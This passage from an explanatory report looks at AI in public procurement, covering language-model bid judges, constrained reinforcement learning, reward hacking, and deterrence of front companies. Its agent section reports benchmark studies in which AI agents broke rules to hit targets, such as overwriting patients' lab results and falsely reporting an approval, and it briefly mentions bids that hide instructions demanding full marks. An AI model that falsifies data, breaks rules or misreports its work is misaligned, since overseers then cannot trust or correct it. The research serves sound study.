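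#### Length and wording

Some weaknesses of language-model judges favour firms that write well or at length. In a separate test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each answer was too brief, too long or about right. It identified 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long. A language-model judge might therefore criticise a thin bid but not a padded one. Earlier research has found that such judges can favour long answers, but this test doesn't show that the model gives longer answers higher marks on other criteria.

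None of these studies varied the polish of the writing while keeping the content fixed, so they can't show how much a firm would gain from hiring a professional bid writer. A model may also follow instructions that a bidder hides in its bid, such as a demand for full marks.

#### Judges that share their mistakes

A buyer might ask a second model to check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. Because the two kinds of system work so differently, one might expect them to make different mistakes.

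AI evaluators mostly did not apply the weights and priorities they were given. The researchers selected the verdicts on which a decision model called Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human marks. Three language models from different companies repeated the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

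On criteria with several levels, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters. Inconsistent human marking could explain some of this, so the models were not necessarily wrong every time they disagreed with the raters. But three AI systems all giving a bid 18 out of 20 is much less reassuring than three officials giving it that score separately.

#### Doubtful marks

One doubtful judgment can decide a close comparison. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone who is nervous about an interview, one warm and one curt. A model judges them on five equally weighted criteria and wrongly credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone, so that reply wins by four criteria to three.

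Their remedy is to ask about each criterion in six different wordings and reduce its weight if the answers vary. This brought the models' choices closer to human preferences. But a public buyer can't reduce a weight that the law has fixed. Social promises are likely to be among the harder things to mark, so the method could lower a mandatory 20% weight without the buyer noticing. The buyer could still ask in six wordings and pass the mark to an official when the answers differ.

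### Putting the formula in ordinary code

When a statute sets the formula for combining marks, the marks determine the result, so a language model can mark each bid and a few lines of ordinary code can calculate the total. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* software already does this. It has a model assess one criterion at a time, then multiplies the results by their weights and adds them up. Pan, Xia and colleagues also recommend separating the marking from the rule that combines the marks.

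With this division, the same marks always produce the same winner. The calculation no longer depends on the order in which the bids arrive or on which model is used. A hidden instruction in a bid might still raise one of that bid's marks, but it can't change the weights. In a lawsuit over an AI evaluation, the court could repeat the calculation and concentrate on whether the marks were reasonable.

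*JudgeProfile* offers some direct evidence that explicit weights work better. Cao and colleagues kept each model's judgments on the 87 qualities but combined them using weights calculated from a set of reference choices. Average agreement with reference choices held out from that calculation rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. However, a public buyer would take its weights from the law instead of calculating them from examples, and the improvement is modest, partly because the models still had to judge the individual qualities. When two models chose different overall winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy.

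Other legal forms can also go into code. A set-aside becomes a yes-or-no test that removes ineligible bids, and a 10% price preference becomes a multiplication. Strict priorities and minimum marks need their own instructions. The triage study suggests a similar approach for decisions based on probabilities. The model estimates the probability of an emergency, and a separate program applies a threshold that experts chose from cases they reviewed. Yamin and colleagues point out that a threshold chosen this way can also compensate for a model whose estimates are consistently too high or too low, as long as the model ranks the cases well.

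Code can't supply a weight that the tender doesn't contain. If the buyer has said only that quality is more important than price, a program can check whether one bid wins under every weighting that puts quality above price. If no bid does, officials have to make the choice and explain it. Someone also has to check the code against the statute, especially if a language model wrote the code, because a model can turn a strict priority into a weight, as Ceyhan's courier system did.

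Everything else depends on the model's marks, and the program cannot detect whether the model overlooked a promise, gave every bid nearly the same score, or accepted confident prose as evidence. Even without any reading or arithmetic errors, the evaluation would not expose a front company like C, whose papers are in order.

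## What happens when a system is trained to optimise under a legal constraint?

A buyer that awards many similar contracts might train a system to choose the bids, instead of programming a formula into it. The system would get feedback on the price of each choice and its score on the social goal, and gradually learn to buy cheaply within the law. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on this with public contracts. The evidence comes from simulated robots, chatbots and other systems trained under different constraints, and from tests of AI agents whose performance target conflicts with a rule.

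### How a multiplier enforces a limit

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, a number that its developers calculate from the results. The system's way of choosing, which may involve chance, is called its policy. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number and limits its average. For a robot, the second number might be the number of collisions, which has to stay below a maximum on average. For a buyer, it would be the social score, which has to stay above a minimum on average.

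Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write the problem as

maximise v₀, subject to v₁ ≥ θ

where v₀ is the average reward, v₁ is the average of the second number, and θ (theta) is the minimum. They solve it with a Lagrangian, as a buyer could for a yearly target. The system maximises v₀ + μ × (v₁ − θ), in which the multiplier μ (mu) acts as a bonus for each unit of the second number. A buyer who knows every premium in advance can calculate the right bonus. A learning system has to find it, so the training program changes the multiplier after each round:

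new μ = old μ + step size × (θ − v₁), or zero if the result is negative

The multiplier rises while the average is below the minimum and falls while it is above.

Suppose a buyer repeatedly chooses among bids A, B and C, and the law requires an average measured score of 10. The system is rewarded for a lower price and receives a bonus for each point of measured score. The bonus starts at zero. After each round, it rises by 5,000 for each point the chosen bid scores below 10 and falls by 5,000 for each point above 10. The system first picks A, the cheapest bid, which scores 4, so the bonus rises to 30,000 a point. C costs 1.5 million more than A and scores 16 points higher, so the system keeps picking A until the bonus exceeds 93,750 a point. After four rounds the bonus reaches 120,000, and the system picks C. C scores 20, so the bonus falls by 50,000 and the system returns to A. From the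 sixth round, the choices repeat in a cycle of eight, with five awards to A and three to C, and the measured score averages exactly 10 over each cycle.

Developers could instead set a fixed bonus or penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, points out that the result then depends heavily on a hand-picked number, and that the system may keep favouring profitable actions that break the limit. In the example, the system would always choose A and miss the minimum with a fixed bonus of 90,000, but would always choose C with a bonus of 100,000, at a cost of 11.5 million every time. Even 93,750 would not work, because A and C would tie and the system would have no basis for deciding how often to choose each. The right number also changes when prices do, and only a multiplier adjusts to that automatically.

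*CSPO* (2026) describes how the standard adjustments can overshoot a limit and swing back and forth, as they do here between A and C. If the developers stopped training after any round and kept the latest policy, the system would always choose the same bid. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the method guarantees only that the average over all of training will converge, not that the final policy will. Two recent papers try to fix this. *CSPO* scales each correction to how sensitive the constraint is, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method for language models in which the final policy also converges.

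For these three bids, the best policy is to choose randomly between A and C, which a public buyer would struggle to explain to the losing firms. With more varied tenders, the system could reach its required average score by choosing high-scoring bids in the tenders where they cost least.

### A constraint met with false scores

C's score of 20 points is false, and its true score is 2. The table compares the cheapest mix of awards under each score.

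| | C scored 20 (false) | C scored 2 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest mix of awards | C 37.5%, A 62.5% | B 75%, A 25% |
| Average price | 10.56 million | 10.6 million |
| Average measured score | 10 | 10 |
| Average true score | 3.25 | 10 |
| Bonus per point at which the mix balances | 93,750 | 100,000 |

The system meets its constraint in both cases, but with the false score it delivers less than a third of the required social benefit, and B, the honest firm, wins no contracts instead of three-quarters of them. The buyer would have done better with no social goal, because always choosing A costs 10.0 million and delivers an actual social benefit of 4.

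The multiplier can't be used to detect the false score, because it changes only in response to the measured average, which is 10 either way. As with the yearly target, the front company even makes the social goal look easier to meet, because the bonus is slightly lower with C's false score than with its true one.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines a similar failure in language models. The model generates several answers, a learned safety check rejects some, and the system picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. "Safety hacking" happens when the chosen answer passes the check but breaks the real safety rule. Giving no answer does not count as safety hacking, just as a buyer who cancels the tender avoids C.

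Updating the multiplier with audited results instead of measured scores may not be a sufficient remedy. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample. A system can choose a safe action, with no reward and no harm, or an unsafe one, with a reward of 1 and a harm of 1. The limit is zero harm. The system predicts consequences with a learned model that has no data on the harm, so it predicts zero harm for both actions. The real harm raises the multiplier indefinitely, but any multiplier times a predicted harm of zero is still zero, so the system keeps choosing the unsafe action.

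In the repeated tender, the same remedy would make things worse. A truly delivers 4 and C delivers 2, so audits would report a shortfall every time and the bonus would keep rising. The system would still credit C with 20 points, so once the bonus passed 93,750, it would choose C for every contract and the true average would fall to 2. Someone would at least notice the endless rise, but the system would switch to B only if C's own score were corrected.

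### What an average can hide

Even with honest scores, a constraint on an average lets individual contracts fall short. In the honest mix, a quarter of the contracts go to A, which scores 4. That is fine if the law sets a target for the year, but not if it requires 10 points on every contract.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reports this problem in simulated missions. Two training methods each produced a policy whose violations stayed within the limit on average but exceeded it in one type of mission. Another run of each method stayed within the limit in every type of mission. A buying system could similarly meet its yearly average through catering contracts while doing nothing for trainees in construction.

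Researchers see the same weakness in older tests. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, methods with a multiplier kept to limits on unsafe behaviour more consistently than a rival called constrained policy optimisation. Neither approach guaranteed safety in every run, and errors in estimating unsafe behaviour could also push the average over the limit.

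### Training with a strict priority

A legislature might want the social goal to come first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed methods for training systems to follow lexical rules, which rank goals in this way. One applies a tolerance band to the system's estimates of how well each action will do. Another trains the system on the first goal, records the level it reaches, and uses a multiplier to hold that level while the system improves on the second.

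Lexicographic training differs from constrained training mainly in that the system finds the best level it can reach and uses that as the limit, instead of a limit somebody set in advance. This is useful if nobody knows what is achievable. With the social goal first and a small tolerance, the system would find that the best measured score is 20 and give every contract to C, rather than 37.5% of them.

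C's false score can also affect the choice between honest bids. With a tolerance of eight points, B and C are both close enough to the top score, and B wins because it is cheaper. If C had its true score, B would have the top score, 12. A's 4 points would be just within the tolerance, and A would win on price.

Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic methods with constrained methods in three simulations. In a grid with unsafe squares, two of the lexicographic methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods. A third was the safest of all but earned no reward. In the hardest simulation, driving through a busy junction, every method crashed about as often as a driver acting at random, though the systems still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing "gracefully", because the system falls back on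 its second goal when the first is too difficult.

A public buyer might not want this fallback, because a system that can't satisfy the legal duty then uses the poor level it reached as its standard and moves on to saving money. A constrained system with a fixed legal minimum would keep raising its multiplier, so anyone monitoring it could see the failure. The mathematics of lexicographic training is also less settled. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods as rules of thumb without guarantees, some of which failed to reach the goal.

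Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, used a method called Self-Priority Alignment to train language models to put harmlessness or honesty strictly before helpfulness. The model writes several answers to each question, scores them on both goals, and then writes an improved answer. After filtering out unreliable scores, the researchers pair the answers. In each pair, they prefer the answer with the higher harmlessness score, or the more helpful one if the harmlessness scores are equal. They then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones.

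On one set of risky questions, training with a strict order of the two goals raised the harmlessness score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. A version trained with a 90/10 weighting of the goals was just as harmless but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness, so the strict order did not reduce helpfulness on these questions. On another set, which the model had not trained on, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

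The method also applies the priority less strictly than its definition suggests. Each pair of answers influences the training according to the difference between their total scores. Suppose the preferred answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and the other scores 8 and 6. Both total 14, so the pair has no influence, even though the goals conflict and the priority is supposed to decide. A developer who adapted the method for tenders would need to check for such cases. They would also need scores from another source, because a model that marks its own answers during training lacks independence, much like a firm that certifies itself.

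### Rewarding a proxy only up to a point

Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The predicted rating is a proxy, and if training pushes it too far, the answers get worse. Moskovitz and colleagues studied this by training the early language model GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. They rewarded it for using wording similar to a reference reply and for having the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they judged the results by an average of several other measures of language quality and variety.

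As training raised either proxy, quality first improved and then declined. The researchers call the turning point the proxy point. They then trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour while hitting a target on each proxy. In the best version, the multiplier could become negative, so the model lost reward for overshooting. This version produced better replies than training with fixed weights, even though those weights were the best from ten trial runs. It also held up better when training ran three times as long.

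Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced quality, so they had to be accurate. The best pair of targets also differed from the two turning points that the researchers found by training on each proxy alone, so a buyer with several social criteria could not safely set each limit separately. These results come from one small model and two proxies, and the researchers needed a measure of real quality to find the turning points.

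A target like this suits a proxy that is reliable at first but becomes less reliable the harder it is optimised. If each name earns points, a contractor who can properly train only eight people might list 20. Stopping the points at eight would remove the incentive to add the other 12. The cap would not help against C, whose certificate is false from the start. Every contract that moves from A to C raises the measured average and lowers the true one, so the turning point is at 4, the score the buyer gets without any social goal.

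### When a proxy cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. It calls a proxy and a true goal hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy score while lowering the average true score, and unhackable if no such change exists.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no plan that earns more reward leaves fewer rooms clean. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves more of the house dirty. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit some things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

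Their main theorem is much less encouraging. If the system can use any policy, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives all policies the same value. The result still holds if the system is limited to policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy, or to policies that involve only a little chance.

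The condition becomes strict when the buyer can choose randomly among bids, as another invented tender shows. Three bids have measured scores of 4, 12 and 20 and true scores of 4, 6 and 20. The proxy ranks them correctly, so switching from one bid to another with a higher measured score never lowers the true score. Suppose the buyer gives 45% of contracts to the top bid and 55% to the bottom one, so that the measured and true averages are both 11.2. If the buyer then switches to the middle bid for every contract, the measured average rises to 12 but the true average falls to 6. In repeated awards, a proxy must therefore get the relative sizes of the differences between bids right, as well as their order.

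If the system has a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A pass/fail certificate is one example for a single award without a lottery, provided no failing bid is truly better than a passing one. C's certificate violates that condition, because C passes with a true score of 2 and A fails with 4. Over a year of tenders, combinations of awards can have much the same effect as a lottery.

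Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because a pair counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training would probably never find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true goal under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true result than that policy. A certificate could pass the correlation test if most certified firms were honest. But if the reference policy were to buy the cheapest bid, maximising the measured score would replace A, whose true score is 4, with C, whose true score is 2. The certificate would therefore be hackable under this definition too.

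Skalse and colleagues suggest constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative to pure reward maximisation. It can stop a system from pursuing one number without limit, but in the repeated tender the false number is in the constraint itself.

### Agents that break rules to meet a target

Constrained training makes the legal limit part of what the system optimises. But an official is more likely to give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) a written rule and a target. The agent may then understand the rule and still break it.

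*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents in 40 invented work scenarios. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, treated these results as "data entry errors" without evidence, overwrote them with lower numbers and so met its target. An agent with a yearly target for buying from disadvantaged firms could do something similar if it could edit the supplier directory.

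Each scenario had two versions, one that required the agent to achieve the result and one that only described the result as desirable. Four AI models graded the record of each run, but a model's grades of its own runs did not count. The researchers treated a median grade of 3 or more out of 5 as deliberate misconduct.

In results updated in May 2026, violation rates varied widely across the 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while the rate was 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Models still broke the rules when the instructions were softer. In 109 cases, a model broke them under both the strict and softer versions of a scenario, compared with 50 cases under only the strict version and 30 under only the softer one.

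When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own misconduct, the models rated it unethical in 247 of 298 runs, so ignorance of the rules does not explain most of it. In newer models, the violation rate fell in five of nine families and rose in four, including from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. A buyer who upgrades an agent after testing it would therefore have to test it again.

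These rates do not predict how often an agent would break procurement law. The scenarios contained deliberate loopholes, such as checking that a safety log exists but not that its contents are genuine. No human verified the grades. Small differences in setting also had large effects. Agents manipulated statistics in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application.

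*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether it matters where an agent finds the rule. The researchers ran 12 open-weight models through 97 office scenarios in which the agent could not finish its task without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needed two signatures but had only one, and nobody was available to sign. In some runs the user stated the rule along with the task, and in others the rule was in an internal document that the task mentioned. The researchers also compared ordinary runs with runs in which they told the agent to keep going until it finished and sent up to six automated reminders if it stopped.

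| Where the agent found the rule | Violations in ordinary runs | Violations when told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations in the persistent runs, the rule had appeared in full before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Violation rates varied widely between models, from 1.0% to 89.7% for document rules in persistent runs. The study included no proprietary models. The pressure to finish came from instructions, so a model trained to be persistent might behave differently.

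Legal preferences usually resemble the document condition. Canada's 33% rule, for instance, was in a purchasing manual that even human officials misread. An official who asks an agent to get a contract signed by Friday and assumes it will follow the manual may be taking a larger risk than one who repeats the rule in the request.

The agents' reports of what they had done were unreliable. Lee and colleagues had another model examine 178 violations from the persistent runs, and in 60 of them the agent's final report claimed that it had complied. In one case, Muse Glimmer 30B had to submit a regulatory return that still lacked the finance chief's approval. It added a note saying he had approved the return by email, submitted it, and stated in its report that he had approved it. The researchers knew this was false because they had built the scenario and kept the tools' logs.

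## Which designs make meeting the goal cheaper than faking it?

The researchers who tested these agents could expose a false report because they kept the logs. A public buyer has no comparable record of what a firm does, so it needs an arrangement in which a firm does better by serving the social goal than by faking it. In the invented tender, faking is far cheaper. B charges 0.8 million more than A for eight extra social points, or 100,000 a point. The established firm behind C pays 0.3 million to use a certificate that raises its score from 2 to 20, or less than 17,000 a point.

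### Published rules and stricter rules

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this kind of problem mathematically. An evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Each applicant changes whatever the rule measures if acceptance is worth more to them than the money and effort the change would take. The evaluator expects this and looks for the rule that most accurately classifies applicants as they were before they changed anything.

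Their example is a school that finds children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and a family would buy up to 40 books to secure a place. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, families with 60 books will buy 40 more and leave them unread. If it publishes 140, only families that already have at least 100 will meet it. The school then admits the children it wanted, but a family with 110 books has to buy 30 it doesn't need.

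Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified applicants of getting accepted the "social burden". They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, when an evaluator raises its threshold to become more accurate, the burden also increases. Disadvantaged groups can bear more of it, and the gap widens as the evaluator becomes more accurate, which is a problem for a preference programme meant to help those groups.

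Raising the pass mark wouldn't stop C. A higher pass mark works when honest applicants start closer to it than cheats do and each further step costs more. C's certificate costs the same whether the pass mark is 10 or 14, and a pass mark of 14 excluded both honest firms and left only C, which is a front.

### When a rule can reward real effort

Applicants can also respond to a rule by improving. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an evaluator can make them prefer improving to gaming the rule. In its classroom example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to both the test and the homework. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 marks to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone.

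Cheating raises the mark on either piece of work faster than studying does. But an hour's study raises both marks, and matching it would take 80 minutes of cheating, 40 on each piece. Studying is therefore the fastest way to raise both together, and the teacher can encourage it by weighting the marks fairly evenly. If marks rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds will work. Outside that range, the student does best by cheating on the more heavily weighted piece.

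If cheating added 5 marks an hour instead of 3, the student could match an hour's study with 48 minutes of cheating. No rule that rewards higher marks could then make study worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum will encourage the real work unless a substitute takes less effort, in which case a more complicated formula won't help either.

C's certificate fails the test badly because it costs a sixth as much per point as real work. As long as that is true, reweighting the social criteria will not lead a firm that cares only about its score to do the work. The buyer has to change what it measures or make faking more expensive.

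One way to change the measure is to score several things that real work produces together. Training someone produces a payroll entry, a tax record and an exam result, whereas a firm that invents a trainee has to forge each of them separately. The weights still matter, because if nearly all the points depend on payroll entries, a firm may gain by forging only those. The result also assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into marks and that applicants understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the second assumption, which may not hold for a small firm without a bid specialist.

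### How much detection is enough

Inspections make faking more expensive. Let G be what a front gains from a contract, p the probability that inspectors catch it, and F the penalty it then pays, on top of losing the gain. Its expected result is

(1 − p) × G − p × F

This is negative, so a front that cares only about money stays away, when

p > G / (G + F)

If the front would gain 1.5 million and the penalty is 6 million, the detection threshold is 1.5 / 7.5, or 20%. The table shows the penalty needed to deter the same front at other detection rates.

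| Chance that inspectors catch the front | Penalty needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 6.0 |
| 10% | 13.5 |
| 5% | 28.5 |
| 1% | 148.5 |

A legislature can set a penalty of 148.5 million, but a shell company rarely has that much to lose. If the shell owns 0.5 million and nobody else is liable, the real penalty is 0.5 million, and only a detection rate above 75% would deter it. The law therefore has to penalise the established firm behind the shell, through fines or exclusion from other contracts.

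The probability in the formula is also lower than the inspection rate. If inspectors visit 20% of winners and recognise half the fronts they visit, and half of those cases end in a penalty, a front faces a 5% risk of being penalised. The penalty would have to be 28.5 million to make up for the inspected fronts that escape it. South Africa's stalled fronting prosecutions weaken deterrence in the same way as a shortage of inspectors.

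*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proves a more general condition in a mathematical model. Only the gain from faking beyond the best honest alternative counts. If the firm could make 0.5 million honestly, that excess is 1.0 million instead of 1.5 million, and the threshold falls from 20% to about 13%. Credit or training that makes honest bids more profitable can therefore reduce the inspections a buyer needs.

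Inspectors also have to cover every way of cheating. Suppose fronts can fake either their ownership or their share of the work, and deterring each kind of fraud takes a 20% chance of detection. If a buyer has only enough inspections to reach 20% on one of them, checking ownership deters nobody, because the fronts find a genuine owner and pass the work to another firm, as Marikina did. Splitting the inspections to reach 10% on each deters nobody either. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that with many overlapping ways to cheat and a fixed number of inspections, the best allocation is extremely hard to compute.

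Once there is enough inspection to deter fronts, more inspection only creates more chances to accuse honest firms. The balance between detection and penalty also matters. Suppose 100 honest winners each make 1.5 million, and inspectors wrongly accuse an honest firm a tenth as often as they catch a front. With 20% detection and a penalty of 6 million, two honest firms would each lose 7.5 million, which is their profit plus the penalty. With 1% detection and a penalty of 148.5 million, there is a one-in-ten chance that one of the 100 loses 150 million. The expected total loss is 15 million under both systems, but few firms could survive losing 150 million. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a planner who counts the harm to the wrongly accused would choose more detection and milder penalties, while an institution that ignores this harm would choose less detection and harsher penalties.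 They tested the theory only in simulations.

### Paying for results

A buyer can change the proxy from a promise to a result by holding back part of the price until the result is delivered. Suppose each social point in the invented tender stands for one trainee, and each trainee costs a firm 100,000. A copies B's promise of 12 trainees but plans to train only four, which saves it 800,000. If the buyer holds back 125,000 for each promised trainee until that trainee finishes, A would forfeit 1 million on the missing eight, so it would be 200,000 better off training them.

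The buyer only has to hold back more money for each place than a real trainee costs, so it doesn't need to know how much A would gain from winning. If its checks catch only half of the invented trainees, it has to hold back more than 200,000 per place. The method doesn't affect C, whose score comes from its certificate, unless the buyer also ties payment to proof that C's own staff did the work.

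Publishing performance measures, as British policy requires for large contracts, replaces the promise with a reported figure that a rival or disappointed trainee may contradict. But suppliers can inflate figures they report themselves. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) proposes a statistical check that uses data from before anyone had a reason to lie. It assumes that false reports don't change real outcomes. For example, inventing apprentices doesn't produce the qualifications and higher wages that real apprentices later earn. A buyer could use this check to estimate how much its suppliers exaggerate overall, but only after those outcomes appear.

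Clawback means recovering money after the buyer discovers a fraud. If the buyer recovers only the gain from the current contract, then F is zero and the threshold is 100%, so a front has nothing to lose by trying. Recovering gains from earlier contracts as well is a much stronger deterrent. A front that has made 13.5 million from nine contracts would risk all of it on the tenth, and a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. This doesn't deter fraud on the first contract, needs a clear legal basis, and works only if the money can still be recovered.

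### Following owners and payments

Buyers could check who owns a certified firm, but better software can't recover some of the links missing from ownership records. In *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, Bingham (2026) removed 84,172 known links between owners and companies from leaked offshore records, then tested whether the remaining records could be used to tell the true links from decoys. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was exactly 0.5 for the 20.6% of owners with no other recorded links. It was 0.56 for owners with one other link and 0.96 for those with more than 40.

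Bingham proves that no method using only the pattern of links can beat guessing for the isolated owners. He recommends investigating the services that supply stand-in directors and the addresses where many companies are registered, which have plenty of links. *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement* (Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla, 2023) takes a related approach, using shared owners and managers to group the shell companies in two documented corruption cases in Mexico. Those cases were already known, so they don't show how many honest firms the method would wrongly connect.

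Such errors are common when software compares similar names. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) found that one method for identifying related companies made no false matches on random pairs. It wrongly matched 3.2% to 4.6% of pairs that looked alike, which are the ones a working system has to classify. A buyer that compared each winner with 100 similar names could expect three to five false links per winner.

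Payments offer better evidence against a front with a genuine owner. A buyer could require the winner to run the contract through a separate bank account and let inspectors check whether most of the money went straight to an ineligible company. This is a proposal, but tax research suggests that payment data can reveal fraud. *Ghosting the tax authority* examined purchases from "ghost" firms in Ecuador, which sold fake invoices to companies that wanted to reduce their taxable profit. These purchases clustered at the end of the tax year, at round numbers, and just below $5,000, the amount at which firms had to pay through the formal financial system. A front is harder to spot this way, because somebody does the work and the invoices can be accurate. The cluster below $5,000 also suggests that fronts will split their payments if a buyer inspects only those above a certain size.

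### What machine detection can do

Software can search these records for suspicious firms. *Using data analytics to distinguish legitimate and illegitimate shell companies* (Tiwari, Gepp and Kumar, 2025) reports models that identified shells used for money laundering with an accuracy of 88.17% to 97.85%. Those shells may look different from procurement fronts, and even an accurate model can produce many false accusations when fraud is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 certified firms are fronts, and a model classifies 90% of fronts and 90% of honest firms correctly. It flags 45 fronts and 95 honest firms, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. If it classifies 97.85% of each group correctly, it flags about 49 fronts and 20 honest firms.

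In procurement, researchers often can't calculate an error rate. Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas (2025), in *Learning from sanctioned government suppliers*, trained models on 2.3 million Mexican contracts. Their known cases came from 1,673 sanctioned suppliers, 748 of which had issued invoices for fake transactions. Nobody had confirmed that the other suppliers were honest, so the researchers measured how high each model ranked the known cases. On average, the best model found 2.3 times as many known cases as random guessing, while a conventional index of warning signs did worse than guessing.

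The sanctions also reflect where auditors look. About 75% of the contracts were awarded without competition, which leaves fewer records to audit. Suppliers that relied almost entirely on such contracts got lower risk scores, possibly because auditors had rarely caught them. If a buyer trained a model on past fronting cases, the model could miss the same kinds of front that past inspectors missed.

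Inspection capacity is another constraint. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) ranked 550 firms by fraud risk and estimated that about five cases had escaped detection, with an 80% interval from zero to eight. The researchers concentrated on the six highest-ranked firms because the tax authority had limited capacity for follow-up inspections.

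The most useful test took place in an Indian state, where researchers used a model to search tax returns for firms that did not exist. Reich (2019), a member of the team, expected at least 75% of the model's 400 most suspicious firms to be bogus. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspections of the flagged firms confirmed the model's accuracy. But compared with a random group of firms that the researchers had withheld from inspection, the inspections did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or the tax recovered. The team blames selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's procedures. In terms of the deterrence condition, inspectors found more fraud, but fraudsters' risk of a penalty may have barely changed.

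### Secret weights and random inspections

Procurement law leaves buyers little room to prevent gaming by keeping a rule secret, because they generally have to publish their criteria and at least rank them by importance. Secrecy also has practical weaknesses. Hardt and colleagues point out that information can leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from past decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders, who in procurement would include firms with friends in the buyer's office.

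Theoretical results partly support publishing the evaluator's rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the extra error an evaluator makes when applicants have to guess its rule, and give a condition under which hiding the rule increases error. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies applicants who guess from earlier rules, and finds that hiding the current rule raises the guaranteed upper limit on the evaluator's mistakes. Neither result covers every case, and Hardt and colleagues accept that accurate decisions may sometimes require secrecy.

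With random inspection, the buyer can announce that it will inspect 20% of winners, what inspectors will ask for and what penalties apply, and keep secret only which firms it will draw. Every bidder knows the same rules, and a front can't find out in advance whether it needs to prepare for an inspection. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show why the buyer should announce the rate. Firms respond to the risk they expect, so if the real rate is 20% and they believe it is 10%, the buyer pays for 20% and gets the deterrence of 10%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti acknowledge that a hidden rate might help if firms particularly dislike uncertainty, which their model leaves out.

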